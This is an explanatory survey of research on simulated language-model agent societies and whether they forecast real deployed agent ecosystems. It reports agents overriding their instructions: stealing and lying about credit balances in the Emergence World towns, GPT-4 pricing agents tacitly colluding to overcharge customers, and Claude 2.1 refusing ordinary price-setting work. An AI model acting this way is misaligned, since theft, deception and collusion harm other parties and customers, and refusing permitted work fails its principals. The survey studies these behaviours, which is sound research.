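# Simulated language-model societies as forecasts of real AI agent ecosystems

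## What is simulated, what is deployed, and what a forecast would claim

A simulated society is a group of AI agents, each run by a language model, that interact in an environment researchers have built and control, such as a town, a market or an online forum. Most researchers build these societies to learn about people. But companies now sell agents that run on the same models, so a simulated society might also forecast what those agents will do once large numbers of them interact.

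In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a small town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The towns had the same buildings, jobs and laws, and differed only in the models behind the agents. Four towns had homogeneous populations, with all ten agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth had a mixed population, with agents on all four models. The laws forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and the researchers wrote them into the town's constitution, each agent's standing instructions and the tool descriptions. In the mixed town, five of the ten agents still stole, 24 times in total. The two uses of simulation differ in whether they treat these thefts as evidence about people or about the agents that a company will sell next year.

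The simulation provides little evidence about people. The all-Claude town had no thefts, assaults or arson under the same laws as the other towns, and a human town has no equivalent of swapping the model. The simulation seems to be better evidence about future agents, because businesses can deploy the same models. But the researchers also gave the agents a tool whose only function was to steal credits, the town's currency, and few employers would give an agent such a tool.

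### Models, agents and their surroundings

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. They then train it on examples and ratings to follow instructions and answer as a helpful assistant would, a stage called instruction tuning. By itself, the model does nothing between requests and retains nothing from earlier ones.

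The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do. Turning a model into an agent takes a second piece of software, which the textbook calls a harness and many engineers call a scaffold. The scaffold assembles the text given to the model at each step, passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, saves what should be kept for the next step, and repeats the loop. Changing either the model or the scaffold can change what the agent does.

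A deployed agent also has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for, such as a shopper who wants a cheaper flight or a firm that wants its invoices paid on time. The agents in Emergence World had roles like engineer or conflict mediator, but they had no client outside the town whose money they could lose.

A deployed agent ecosystem consists of AI agents that are run by different people and firms, act on real systems and meet one another there. The makers of a simulated society can choose its models, set its clock and restart it, but no single team can do any of these for a deployed ecosystem. The boundary between the two is sometimes unclear. Akkil and colleagues fed their simulated towns live New York weather and news and allowed limited internet access, so part of what the agents reacted to was real, though the currency, laws and police station were not. Van Duijn and colleagues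 divide agents by use into those that assist people and those that interact with each other, and the second group includes both agents that share out a job and agents that play humans in a simulation.

### The town of 25 characters

Simulated societies of this kind go back to Smallville, a village in the style of the computer game The Sims that Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) described in *Generative Agents*. It had 25 inhabitants, all running on gpt3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each began as one paragraph of description. John Lin, for instance, keeps a pharmacy, loves to help people, and has a wife who teaches at a college and a son who studies music. A character that a model plays in this way is a persona. (Park and colleagues add that verbs like "decide" and "go", when they use them of their agents, are shorthand and imply no human-like agency. The same goes for "steal".)

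The engineering problem was memory. A character's two days in the village produced far more text than the model could read at once, so the scaffold had to choose. It kept a memory stream, a time-stamped list of everything the character had perceived, and gave each entry a score whenever the character had to act:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

A memory's recency score decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the scaffold had last retrieved it. The model rated importance from 1 to 10, giving cleaning a room a 2 and asking one's crush on a date an 8. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. The scaffold rescaled all three scores to between 0 and 1, weighted them equally, and passed the highest-scoring memories to the model.

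Two other components, reflection and planning, used this list. Two or three times a day, the scaffold asked the model what general conclusions its recent memories supported and saved the answers as new memories. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a student named Klaus chose the dormitory neighbour he passed most often if reflection was turned off, but chose Maria, who shared his interest in research, if it was on. For planning, the model outlined the day and then broke it into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch three times, at noon, 12:30 and 1:00.

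For the best-known result, the researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the café and then did not intervene. After two game days, 13 of the 25 characters, including Isabella, said they knew about the party, and the researchers traced each of these answers to a conversation in the character's memory. Five of the twelve other characters who knew about the party came. Three said they had other commitments, and the remaining four said they were interested but had never put the party into their plans for the day.

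Park and colleagues did not test whether the simulated village resembled a real one. They asked 100 people to rank interview answers by believability. Answers from the full scaffold ranked above those from versions without reflection, planning or memory, and above those that paid workers wrote in character. Believability is a weak standard for a forecast, though a fair one for a game. The ranking does show how much the scaffold matters, since every version used the same model.

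The researchers also noticed that the villagers were too agreeable, and suspected that instruction tuning was the cause. Other characters suggested adding a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to Isabella's party, and she rarely said no. When the researchers later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

### People or agents as the target

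Whether Isabella's agreeableness is a defect depends on the simulation's target, the population it is meant to tell us about. It is a defect if the target is a human village, because it misrepresents the villagers. But for a target such as a set of office assistants that run on instruction-tuned models and negotiate with each other, the tendency to adopt one another's wishes is worth investigating.

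*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit that found methodological faults in most of the 576 simulation studies it covered, distinguishes four aims in this research. The first is to use models as stand-ins for humans, to find out whether a given factor produces a given behaviour in people. The second is to find out whether human social behaviour arises spontaneously among the models, which would be a fact about the AI. The third is to engineer a society of agents by prompting it into a desired behaviour, which does not need to be surprising. The fourth and broadest is to characterise how AI societies of any kind behave. Forecasts about deployed agents are closest to this fourth aim, but they also require an inference from the society that the researchers ran to one that nobody designed as a whole.

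Other researchers exclude AI targets by definition. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) define a "sim" as producing data that one can use "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects". They treat the use of social-science methods to understand the models themselves as a neighbouring field. One of their examples is a game that Gao and colleagues tried on language models in 2024. Each player names a whole number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Humans spread their choices widely, with a median of 17, while the models almost always said 19 or 20. Anthis and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, which it is if the models stand in for people. Someone about to deploy bidding agents built on those models against each other would read the same results as a prediction of the agents'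 behaviour.

Simulating people has a large practical advantage over simulating future AI agents, because people already exist and researchers can question them. Anthis and colleagues cite a study that built 1,052 sims from interviews with real participants. The sims predicted those participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. Researchers cannot yet question next year's agents, and even this year's are hard to count.

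### How many agents are at work

In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for overseeing them, since the launch in May. This is a vendor's count, and a registered agent may be idle or may never interact with another agent. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), shows more modest growth. It reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

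Agents are still scarce on the open web. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, classed 0.2% of 9.8 million website visitors over 30 days as agents browsing for a person, and 44% as simpler bots. The low figure for agents is easier to believe because Packer's firm sells agent detection and would gain from a higher one.

Agents most likely meet inside companies. Agent 365 covers other vendors' agents as well as Microsoft's own, which suggests that many firms already run agents from several vendors at once. Agents also meet in a few public places such as Moltbook, a forum where the posters are AI agents. None of the counts above measures encounters between agents, the quantity a forecast about an ecosystem most needs.

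### Four strengths of forecast

"The simulation predicts theft" can mean at least four things, which differ in how closely the simulation has to resemble the real world. Emergence World contains an example of each.

The most modest forecast is that a behaviour can occur. The mixed town shows that agents on current models will sometimes steal from other agents even though their instructions forbid it. One clear instance establishes this for the town, and the finding carries over to deployment if deployed agents have comparable means and opportunities. The absence of a behaviour is much weaker evidence. Ten Claude agents living among themselves stole nothing in 15 days, but one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town stole twice.

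A forecast of direction is a claim about whether a change will increase or decrease something. Grok agents broke the rules against theft, violence and arson in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4% when they lived with agents of other makes. The corresponding forecast is that a Grok agent will behave better among agents of other makes. This could be right even if the simulation exaggerated all rule-breaking tenfold, because it depends only on which rate is lower. The evidence for it is limited, however. The mixed town had three Grok agents, the all-Grok population died out within four days, and the published rates come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues repeated the runs and saw the same broad outcomes, with different numbers.

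Someone choosing between models, or between rules for a marketplace, needs a forecast of how the options rank. The all-Claude town ranked best on crimes, with none, but worst on lies that the researchers could check against the credit ledger, with 18 confirmed cases. Typically, an agent claimed a balance of zero and begged for a credit while it still held some. Survival may explain part of the difference in lies, since ten Claude agents had the full 15 days in which to lie and the Grok agents had four. Akkil and colleagues decline to make statistical claims about how the models rank, and they note that several were cheaper variants rather than their makers' best. They also gave every town the same laws and the same 70% threshold for passing a proposal, so the experiment can't be used to rank rules.

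A forecast of frequency is the most demanding, because the simulation must get the size right as well as the sign and the order. Gemini agents in the mixed town broke a rule in 4.2% of their actions. Applying that figure to purchasing agents requires knowing what counts as an action in a purchasing department and how often the work offers a chance to cheat. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town also varied widely, with individual rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. An insurer pricing the damage from a thousand such agents would set a very different premium depending on which rate it used.

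## The case that simulated agents are samples of the agents to come

The argument from shared nature concludes that simulated agents are better evidence about deployed agents than about humans because, like deployed agents, they are language models in scaffolds. For example, an insurer estimating the theft rate among purchasing agents and a sociologist estimating it in small towns could start with the same simulation, but the simulation seems closer to what the insurer wants to measure.

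Researchers take sides on this question mostly by choosing whether to study AI agents themselves or to use models to study humans. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) treats AI agents as "a completely new kind of economic agent" whose behaviour deserves its own analysis. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) proposes a research field on that basis to study how agents act, adapt and interact in particular situations. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), by contrast, treats the models only as tools for understanding humans.

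### The argument in steps

None of these works sets the argument out in full, so the numbered version below is a reconstruction.

1. The agents in a simulated society are working agents. Each is a particular model in a particular scaffold, and whatever it does in the simulation is something that this combination does.
2. Companies build the agents they deploy from the same commercial models, or from close successors, in scaffolds with the same kinds of parts.
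3. What an agent does depends on its model, its scaffold and its situation, which includes the other agents it meets.
4. So if a simulation uses the model and scaffold that a company will deploy, the simulated and the deployed agents differ only in their situation.
5. People differ from the simulated agents in situation too, and they also differ in being people. No choice of model or scaffold is guaranteed to remove that second difference.
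6. A forecast from such a simulation to the deployed agents therefore has one source of error fewer than a forecast from it to people.

The first step is hard to deny because a simulated society of language-model agents contains actual language-model agents, unlike a computer model of a storm, which contains no rain. The argument is weakest at step 4, because few simulations exactly satisfy its "if" condition. The conclusion also rests on the number of sources of error, not their size, so it doesn't establish which of the two forecasts will be more accurate.

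### The errors in each forecast

A little notation makes the trade visible (it too is a reconstruction). Let $B(m, s, w)$ be the average behaviour, such as a price, of model $m$ in scaffold $s$ and situation $w$, and let $H(w)$ be the average behaviour of people in that situation. A simulation measures $B(m, s, \text{sim})$. If the target is people in the real world, the forecast misses by

$$\underbrace{B(m,s,\text{sim}) - H(\text{sim})}_{\text{person error}} + \underbrace{H(\text{sim}) - H(\text{real})}_{\text{world error}}$$

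If the target is deployed agents that run on model $m'$ in scaffold $s'$, it misses by

$$\underbrace{B(m,s,\text{sim}) - B(m',s,\text{sim})}_{\text{version error}} + \underbrace{B(m',s,\text{sim}) - B(m',s',\text{sim})}_{\text{scaffold error}} + \underbrace{B(m',s',\text{sim}) - B(m',s',\text{real})}_{\text{world error}}$$

Both sums hold by construction because the intermediate quantities cancel. The second sum has no person error, but it adds a version error and a scaffold error. Both sums include a world error, which for people is the difference between their behavior in a laboratory and in life, and for agents is the difference between their behavior in a sandbox and on real systems. We can infer little about the second difference from the first.

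The errors can be positive or negative, so a forecast about people may be right because its two errors cancel. The algebra does not imply that the three errors for agents add up to less than the two for people.

The argument is strongest for a company that tests its own product before launch. It can simulate with the same model and scaffold it will deploy ($m = m'$ and $s = s'$), which makes the version and scaffold errors zero, though no researcher can eliminate the person error this way. The argument is much weaker for an outsider forecasting next year's market, because the models may not exist yet and companies keep their scaffolds secret.

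### Models that set prices

Pricing experiments fit the argument better than simulated towns do, because they test a product a firm could deploy. The researchers ask an off-the-shelf model to help set a seller's price, much as a real seller would. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu (Alibaba's second-hand marketplace) among the companies that have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

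Their simulated market has two firms, each with one product that costs 1 to make. Buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing, and firm $i$, at price $p_i$, sells

$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units per period, for a profit of $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. The 2 is the products' quality, the 0.25 sets how readily buyers switch, and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Two benchmark prices follow from the formula. At the competitive price, 1.47, neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, 1.92, the two firms' joint profit is as large as possible.

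At the monopoly price, each firm earns about 34 per period, compared with 22 at the competitive price. But if one firm cuts its price to 1.70 while the other stays at 1.92, the first would earn about 41 and its rival about 22. Each firm therefore has a reason to undercut the other, and high prices last only if something deters both from doing so. When firms keep prices high without communicating, economists call it tacit collusion.

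Fish and colleagues gave each firm an agent running on GPT-4. The agents could not communicate, and nobody told them the demand formula or that the competitor was a machine. In every period, the scaffold gave each agent the prices from the last 100 periods, its firm's sales and profits, and the plans and insights the agent had written in the previous period. Each run lasted 300 periods, and the researchers averaged prices over the last 50.

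The experiments used two wordings of the instructions, P1 and P2. Both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1 added that the agent should not take actions "which undermine profitability". P2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Over 21 runs with each wording, both produced prices above the competitive level. With P2, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. With P1, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the maximum.

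The extra sentence in P2 told the agents nothing new. When the researchers asked fresh P1 agents whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, all 20 answers were yes. The wording seems to have changed what the agents emphasized in their plans. To test whether the plans mattered, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Researchers can't do this with human sellers, so this kind of evidence is available only when the study is about the agents themselves.

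This strongly supports the forecast that two sellers acting in good faith could give an ordinary model an ordinary instruction and end up overcharging their customers. Asking the model beforehand would not have alerted them to the risk. When the researchers asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT in October 2024, it replied that it would not help a seller collude.

### How far a change of model moves the price

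In February 2026, two years and several model generations after the original P1 experiment, Fish and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.2 and a newer memory design. Prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72, so the tendency persisted. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) kept the original prompts and scaffold but switched to DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but only about 5% of P1 runs exceeded the monopoly price, and the average P2 price fell below the competitive benchmark. For this model, a forecast based on the original results would have been right that P1 raises prices relative to P2 but wrong that both prompts lead to overcharging.

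The differences between companies' models are larger still. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) ran a four-firm version of the market with inexpensive models from four providers, 20 times each for 200 periods. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The profit index below is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits.

| Model behind all four firms | Average price | Profit index | Runs that settled, of 20 |
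|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |

The negative index for GPT-5 nano does not indicate competition. Its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

These results support the argument from shared nature in one way, because each model behaved consistently. In all 220 cases for each model, Gemini firms opened at a price of exactly 3.00 and Claude firms at exactly 2.50. No group of human managers would do that, and anyone about to deploy these two models could use the figures directly. The same results show that a forecast based on the wrong model can be badly wrong. A developer's earlier models are not a safe guide to its later ones either. When Fish and colleagues tested candidate models for their study, two of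 three runs with Claude 2.1 ended because the model refused to set prices.

Measuring each model separately isn't enough. Lee also ran markets with one firm on each of the four models, and the index averaged 0.02, compared with 0.40 across the four single-model markets. So the $m'$ in the version error has to stand for the whole list of models in a market. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) similarly warns that the choice of model can bias the norms that emerge in a society of agents.

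### How far a change of scaffold moves it

The scaffold can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) started with a set-up close to Fish and colleagues', in which the agent sees all past prices, including its rival's, and sets a new price each period. They changed one feature at a time and measured the result on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

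Asking for a set of probabilities over 21 possible prices, instead of a single price, left the index near 1. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved it, and so did replacing the raw history with a summary. Combining all these changes and consulting the model only once every 50 periods lowered the index to 0.13. A seller might well choose such a set-up because calling a model for every price is expensive. Each figure comes from five runs that varied widely, so the effect sizes are rough.

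In another of Bichler and colleagues' markets, where the cheaper seller takes every customer, buyers kept 95% of the available surplus when both pricing agents had the economical scaffold, but 15% when both agents saw all prices and chose a new one every period. They conclude that an audit of a pricing agent has to examine the whole deployed system, not only the prompt and model.

The situation also affects prices, even within a simulation. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two DeepSeek-R1 agents, both instructed to value future profits, priced 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent was instructed to care only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to the competitor's past prices. It rose to 36% with three sellers, then dropped to 11% with four and 3% with five. Lee's four Claude firms kept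 prices high, which suggests that the effect of adding sellers depends on the model. If so, a forecaster cannot measure each error in a separate experiment and add up the results.

The pricing researchers do not apply their findings to the argument from shared nature, but the findings seem to imply that the argument replaces the person error with two others, each of which can be as large as most of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices. A company that knows its model and scaffold can avoid both. An outsider who knows neither can forecast that tacit collusion is possible, and perhaps which wording makes it worse, but has little basis for predicting a price. The world error adds to these errors, and no laboratory market measures it.

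### Why people are the harder target

All this would count against the argument if the person error were small, but a study of compromise suggests that it can be large even where the averages agree. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 agents a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Players chose one of nine locations, and the more rewarding locations carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. They played 120 rounds alone and then 60 in pairs. Each pair foraged at the midpoint of its members' choices and shared the gains and losses. All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, with personas that made them risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking.

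Among both people and agents, bold partners became more careful and careful ones bolder, but their round-by-round behavior differed. People moved more when they were far from their partner, and they tended to give way when the partner had just done so. Agents responded to distance about a fifth as strongly as people did. Their response to the partner's last move was −0.016, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with −0.147 for people. Cautious agents also gave up more ground than bold ones, the reverse of the human pattern.

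A forecast of human compromise based on these agents would get the average roughly right, but for the wrong reason, because the agents don't reciprocate as people do. It would probably fail where reciprocity matters, for instance when one partner suddenly stops giving way. For someone who plans to let two such agents negotiate, the missing reciprocity is a direct finding about how they behave. The study covers only one model, and Okada and colleagues warn that the personas may have made the agents' choices more rigid than people's.

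Other comparisons also find differences between models and people. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) reports that models in laboratory markets reproduced the broad pattern of when human traders follow trends, but were more obstinate than people in one of the two kinds of market. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than those of humans. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half had checked whether the agents varied as much as people do. Most of those that had checked found less variation. As in the number-choosing game, this uniformity need not be an error if the aim is to forecast agents rather than people.

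The difference between the targets also matters to anyone who designs rules for agents. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied agents that submit ranked preferences on their users' behalf in centralized matching procedures, like those that assign applicants to schools. In laboratory experiments, people often misreport their preferences even when honesty is the best strategy. The agents reported truthfully at substantially higher rates than human subjects had in comparable experiments. A designer who expected these agents to misreport as often as people do would overestimate the need to guard against it.

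### Objections to the argument

The replies that follow are inferences from the evidence above, and the works cited do not make them.

One objection is that a model playing a pharmacist in a village produces what a pharmacist might plausibly do, whereas a deployed assistant tries to complete a task for its principal. In the data from Okada and colleagues, when agents foraged alone, the same model chose an average location of 3.1 out of 9 with a risk-averse persona, 7.2 with a risk-seeking one, and 4.3 with no persona. A forecast about assistants based on the risk-seeking agents would have been far off.

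In the notation above, a persona is part of the scaffold, so the objection describes a large scaffold error. The objection is stronger when the deployed agent would not have the simulated role. It is strong against Smallville as evidence about office assistants, and somewhat weaker against Emergence World, whose agents had jobs that a company might assign. It barely applies to the pricing experiments. Fish and colleagues told the model that its task was to assist a user in setting a price. Lee's prompt assigned the role of pricing manager at a firm, but a real firm might assign the same role. A researcher can check a role's effect by rerunning the simulation without it.

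Another objection is that forecasts about future agents, unlike forecasts about people, cannot be tested. Okada and colleagues could measure the person error only because 764 people had already played their game. Keppo and colleagues say that pricing by language models is too recent to have produced public data on any scale. The objection is correct, and it limits how much confidence a forecast about agents deserves. But the error in such a forecast may still be small, even though nobody has measured it.

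Human data are also less of an advantage than they appear. Wu and colleagues point out that a model may have been trained on accounts of the events it is supposed to predict, so a successful forecast may be partly recall. Forecasts about agents can at least be tested in stages. The 2023 and 2024 experiments with GPT-4 implied that later models would also overcharge under P1, and GPT-5.2 did so in later runs. Those runs changed the agents' memory as well as the model, so they tested the version error and part of the scaffold error together. They did not test the world error, because they were also simulations.

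The most serious objection is that findings about simulated agents may soon be out of date, because companies replace their models within months. People change slowly, so a sound finding about them may hold for decades. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) includes an idealised version of this turnover. Successive generations of agents play a game in which they can donate resources to each other, and each new generation represents the release of a new version of GPT, Gemini or Claude. But the results differed markedly between societies built on different base models, so a real release, which changes the model itself, could upset a trend seen across the simulated generations.

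The best reply is that agent simulations are cheap to repeat. All of Garra's experiments, including tests of three possible regulations, cost about $100 in model fees. A regulator or marketplace could rerun a pricing simulation at every major model release and treat each result as valid until the next one. This works for forecasts a few months ahead if the scaffold is known, but a forecast two years ahead is partly a guess about models that nobody has trained yet.

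## The case that results reflect the experimenter's setup

Rerunning a simulation at every model release is useful only if its results come from the agents. Sceptics argue that researchers often write the result into the prompt or the design without noticing. Such a simulation forecasts neither people nor agents, because a different setup would produce a different society.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues simulated how agents come to believe fake news. They told each agent in its prompt that humans often exhibit confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, and instructed it to "demonstrate a similar tendency". The agents did so, and repeated the instruction in their reasoning as they endorsed the false stories.

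### What the audit found

*The PIMMUR Principles* (current version September 2026) reran this simulation and four others. It also checked 576 studies, from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026, against six requirements whose initials spell PIMMUR.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | 85.4% |
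| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry something over from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell from the instructions what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

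Of the 576 studies, 91.1% failed at least one requirement and only 14 met all six. The failures vary widely in seriousness, since a study counts as failing even if it only lacks a comparison with human data. The percentages in the table, however, exclude studies that reported too little to judge. The auditors suspect many of these would have failed, so they treat the pass rates as upper bounds.

To test unawareness, the auditors showed each study's instructions to six recent models and asked what the experiment was. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. In an earlier pilot on 39 papers, older models were correct in 50.8% of cases, and the auditors conclude that more capable models make worse stand-ins for people. The two figures come from different sets of papers, which makes the trend less certain. Models recognised classic games most easily. Only 17% of the studies of strategic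 games passed the test, compared with 88% of the few open-ended societies.

The same six models flagged 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents towards the expected result. This figure is rough, because the models' agreement with human judges on a sample of 33 simulations averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often flagged assigned personality traits, which the human judges accepted as a normal way to make agents differ.

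### Effects that shrank or vanished

In the fake-news rerun, 30 agents discussed a false story for 20 rounds. When the prompt included the sentence about confirmation bias, 56% of them believed the story at the end, averaged over six stories and three runs of each, compared with 33% without the sentence. For scientific falsehoods, such as a story about hurricanes at the equator, all the agents rejected the story within five rounds in nearly every run without the sentence.

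Another rerun concerned Heider's balance theory, which holds that relationships among three people settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. The original prompt told each agent who liked whom, and agents often cited Heider's theory when deciding whom to befriend. When the auditors withheld this information and let agents work it out from conversation, the share of balanced trios fell from 60.7% to 34.4%, with 640 runs in each version. Agents that had befriended two agents who were enemies of each other typically remarked on the conflict but stayed friends with both, contrary to the theory.

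The auditors attribute most of this fall to the agents no longer recognising the theory. But withholding the relationships also gave the agents less information, and an agent that doesn't know who its friends' enemies are cannot take sides. The rerun does not fully separate the two explanations, although some agents noticed a conflict and kept both friends, which supports the auditors' explanation.

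The clearest case of an effect that vanished was the telephone game, a simulation in which 15 agents pass a message along a chain. The original prompt told them to relay it "as accurately as possible". When the auditors deleted that phrase, messages drifted from the original significantly faster, and the drift was no longer statistically distinguishable from that in chains whose agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible.

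One of the other two results was that agents switch to the majority's answer. They did so less often when they had to learn their peers' opinions in conversation instead of reading a tally. The other result, a network in which a few agents have very many friends, still formed when newcomers chose friends through conversation, without seeing how popular each agent was.

The reruns show that a prompt can create a collective behaviour, but not how often this happens. The auditors chose papers that had failed on minimal control or unawareness and had released all their code, and at least four of the five reruns used models from 2023 or 2024.

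### Wording that nobody meant as a hint

Wording that looks neutral is harder to guard against than an obvious hint, which a researcher can delete. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) had Llama models act out a mathematical model of opinion change, in which each person adopts the average view of neighbours who already roughly agree with them. Because the mathematics gives the correct opinion at every step, the researchers could count errors.

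In one setting, the agents ended up on the wrong side of the issue 11.8% of the time with the original prompts. A trivial rewording raised this to 44.0%, and asking for a score in one step instead of two raised it to 49.3%. For Llama 3, removing line breaks and apostrophes cut the average error from 2.1 to 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effects were uneven. In another setting, the trivial rewording raised the error rate only from 15.5% to 18.4%. Both rewordings also changed the prompt that converted an agent's written opinion back into a number, so part of the instability was in the measurement.

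Those models are now old, but much newer ones have the same weakness. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing each time whether to cooperate or defect. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and the other agent got nothing. The researchers gave both agents the persona of a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour.

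Agents on GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when this persona was written as two sentences of prose, but 23.0% of the time when it was written as a bulleted list. The largest gap in cooperation rates between any two of the three formats tested was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The prose version ends with the phrase "while staying competitive", whereas the list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. This small difference in emphasis may explain some of the gap, but few researchers would have expected it to matter so much.

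Interaction can enlarge such an effect. Ye and colleagues also had each agent play against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. Let $S_{\text{fixed}}$ be the average shift in cooperation that the change of format causes against these opponents, and $S_{\text{LLM}}$ the shift when two agents play each other. For GPT-5.2,

$$S_{\text{LLM}} - S_{\text{fixed}} = 75.2 - 27.1 = 48.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

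so testing the agent on its own would have missed most of the effect. The difference was also positive for Claude and Gemini, but it was −8.8 points for DeepSeek, whose agents were slightly less sensitive to the format when they played each other.

Other changes of wording have little effect. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, simulated an epidemic in a town of 100 ChatGPT agents that decided each day whether to stay at home. Changing the agents' names, or replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" it, made no significant difference. Agents were more cautious when the prompt said they "learn" about the virus, as the researchers had predicted, because the word suggests that the danger is new. With only five runs per version, the experiment could have missed small effects, but one would hope to see agents respond to changes in meaning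 and not to synonyms, as they did here.

One result about AI agents themselves also persisted when the setup changed. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how an agent's choice between two opinions depends on the share of other agents that hold each one. With five different introductions to the prompt and three models, agents always followed the majority along an S-shaped curve, but the curve's steepness and position varied. For some pairs of opinions, the wording therefore determined whether a group could get stuck on either one.

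Nobody can tell in advance which changes to a simulation's setup will affect its results, so researchers have to test them. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that stronger claims should require more extensive testing under alternative setups. A claim that something can happen needs evidence that it does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. Policy advice needs the most testing, because readers may take a simulated effect for a prediction.

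### Choices outside the prompt

The prompt is only part of the setup. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that researchers attribute to the agents' social behaviour many outcomes that really come from the environment. They break each step of a simulation into five parts:

1. A visibility rule determines what each agent sees.
2. A scheduler picks the agents that may act.
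3. Those agents choose their actions.
4. The agents' memories and beliefs change.
5. The environment and the network of contacts change in response.

The model behind the agents directly controls only the third part and perhaps some of the fourth. Researchers often settle the rest by default, for example by letting agents take turns in a fixed order. The starting conditions also affect the results. If researchers announce a new regulation by putting it into every agent's prompt, they assume that everyone hears about it at once, although in reality most of the people affected may not notice it for weeks.

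Li and Tao report no experiments of their own, but a second simulation by Ye and colleagues partly supports their argument. In a social network of 100 agents, changing how often agents were active altered how strongly like-minded agents clustered, and this held for all four models. The number of posts each agent saw made much less difference.

Li and Tao reject the view that sufficiently human-like agents would produce realistic societies by themselves, because even a perfect imitation of a person does not specify what information that person receives or which rules are enforced. They acknowledge that spelling out the environment could bring back the rigid rules of older simulations and leave the language models merely narrating them. But they argue that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and schedules, where nobody can inspect them.

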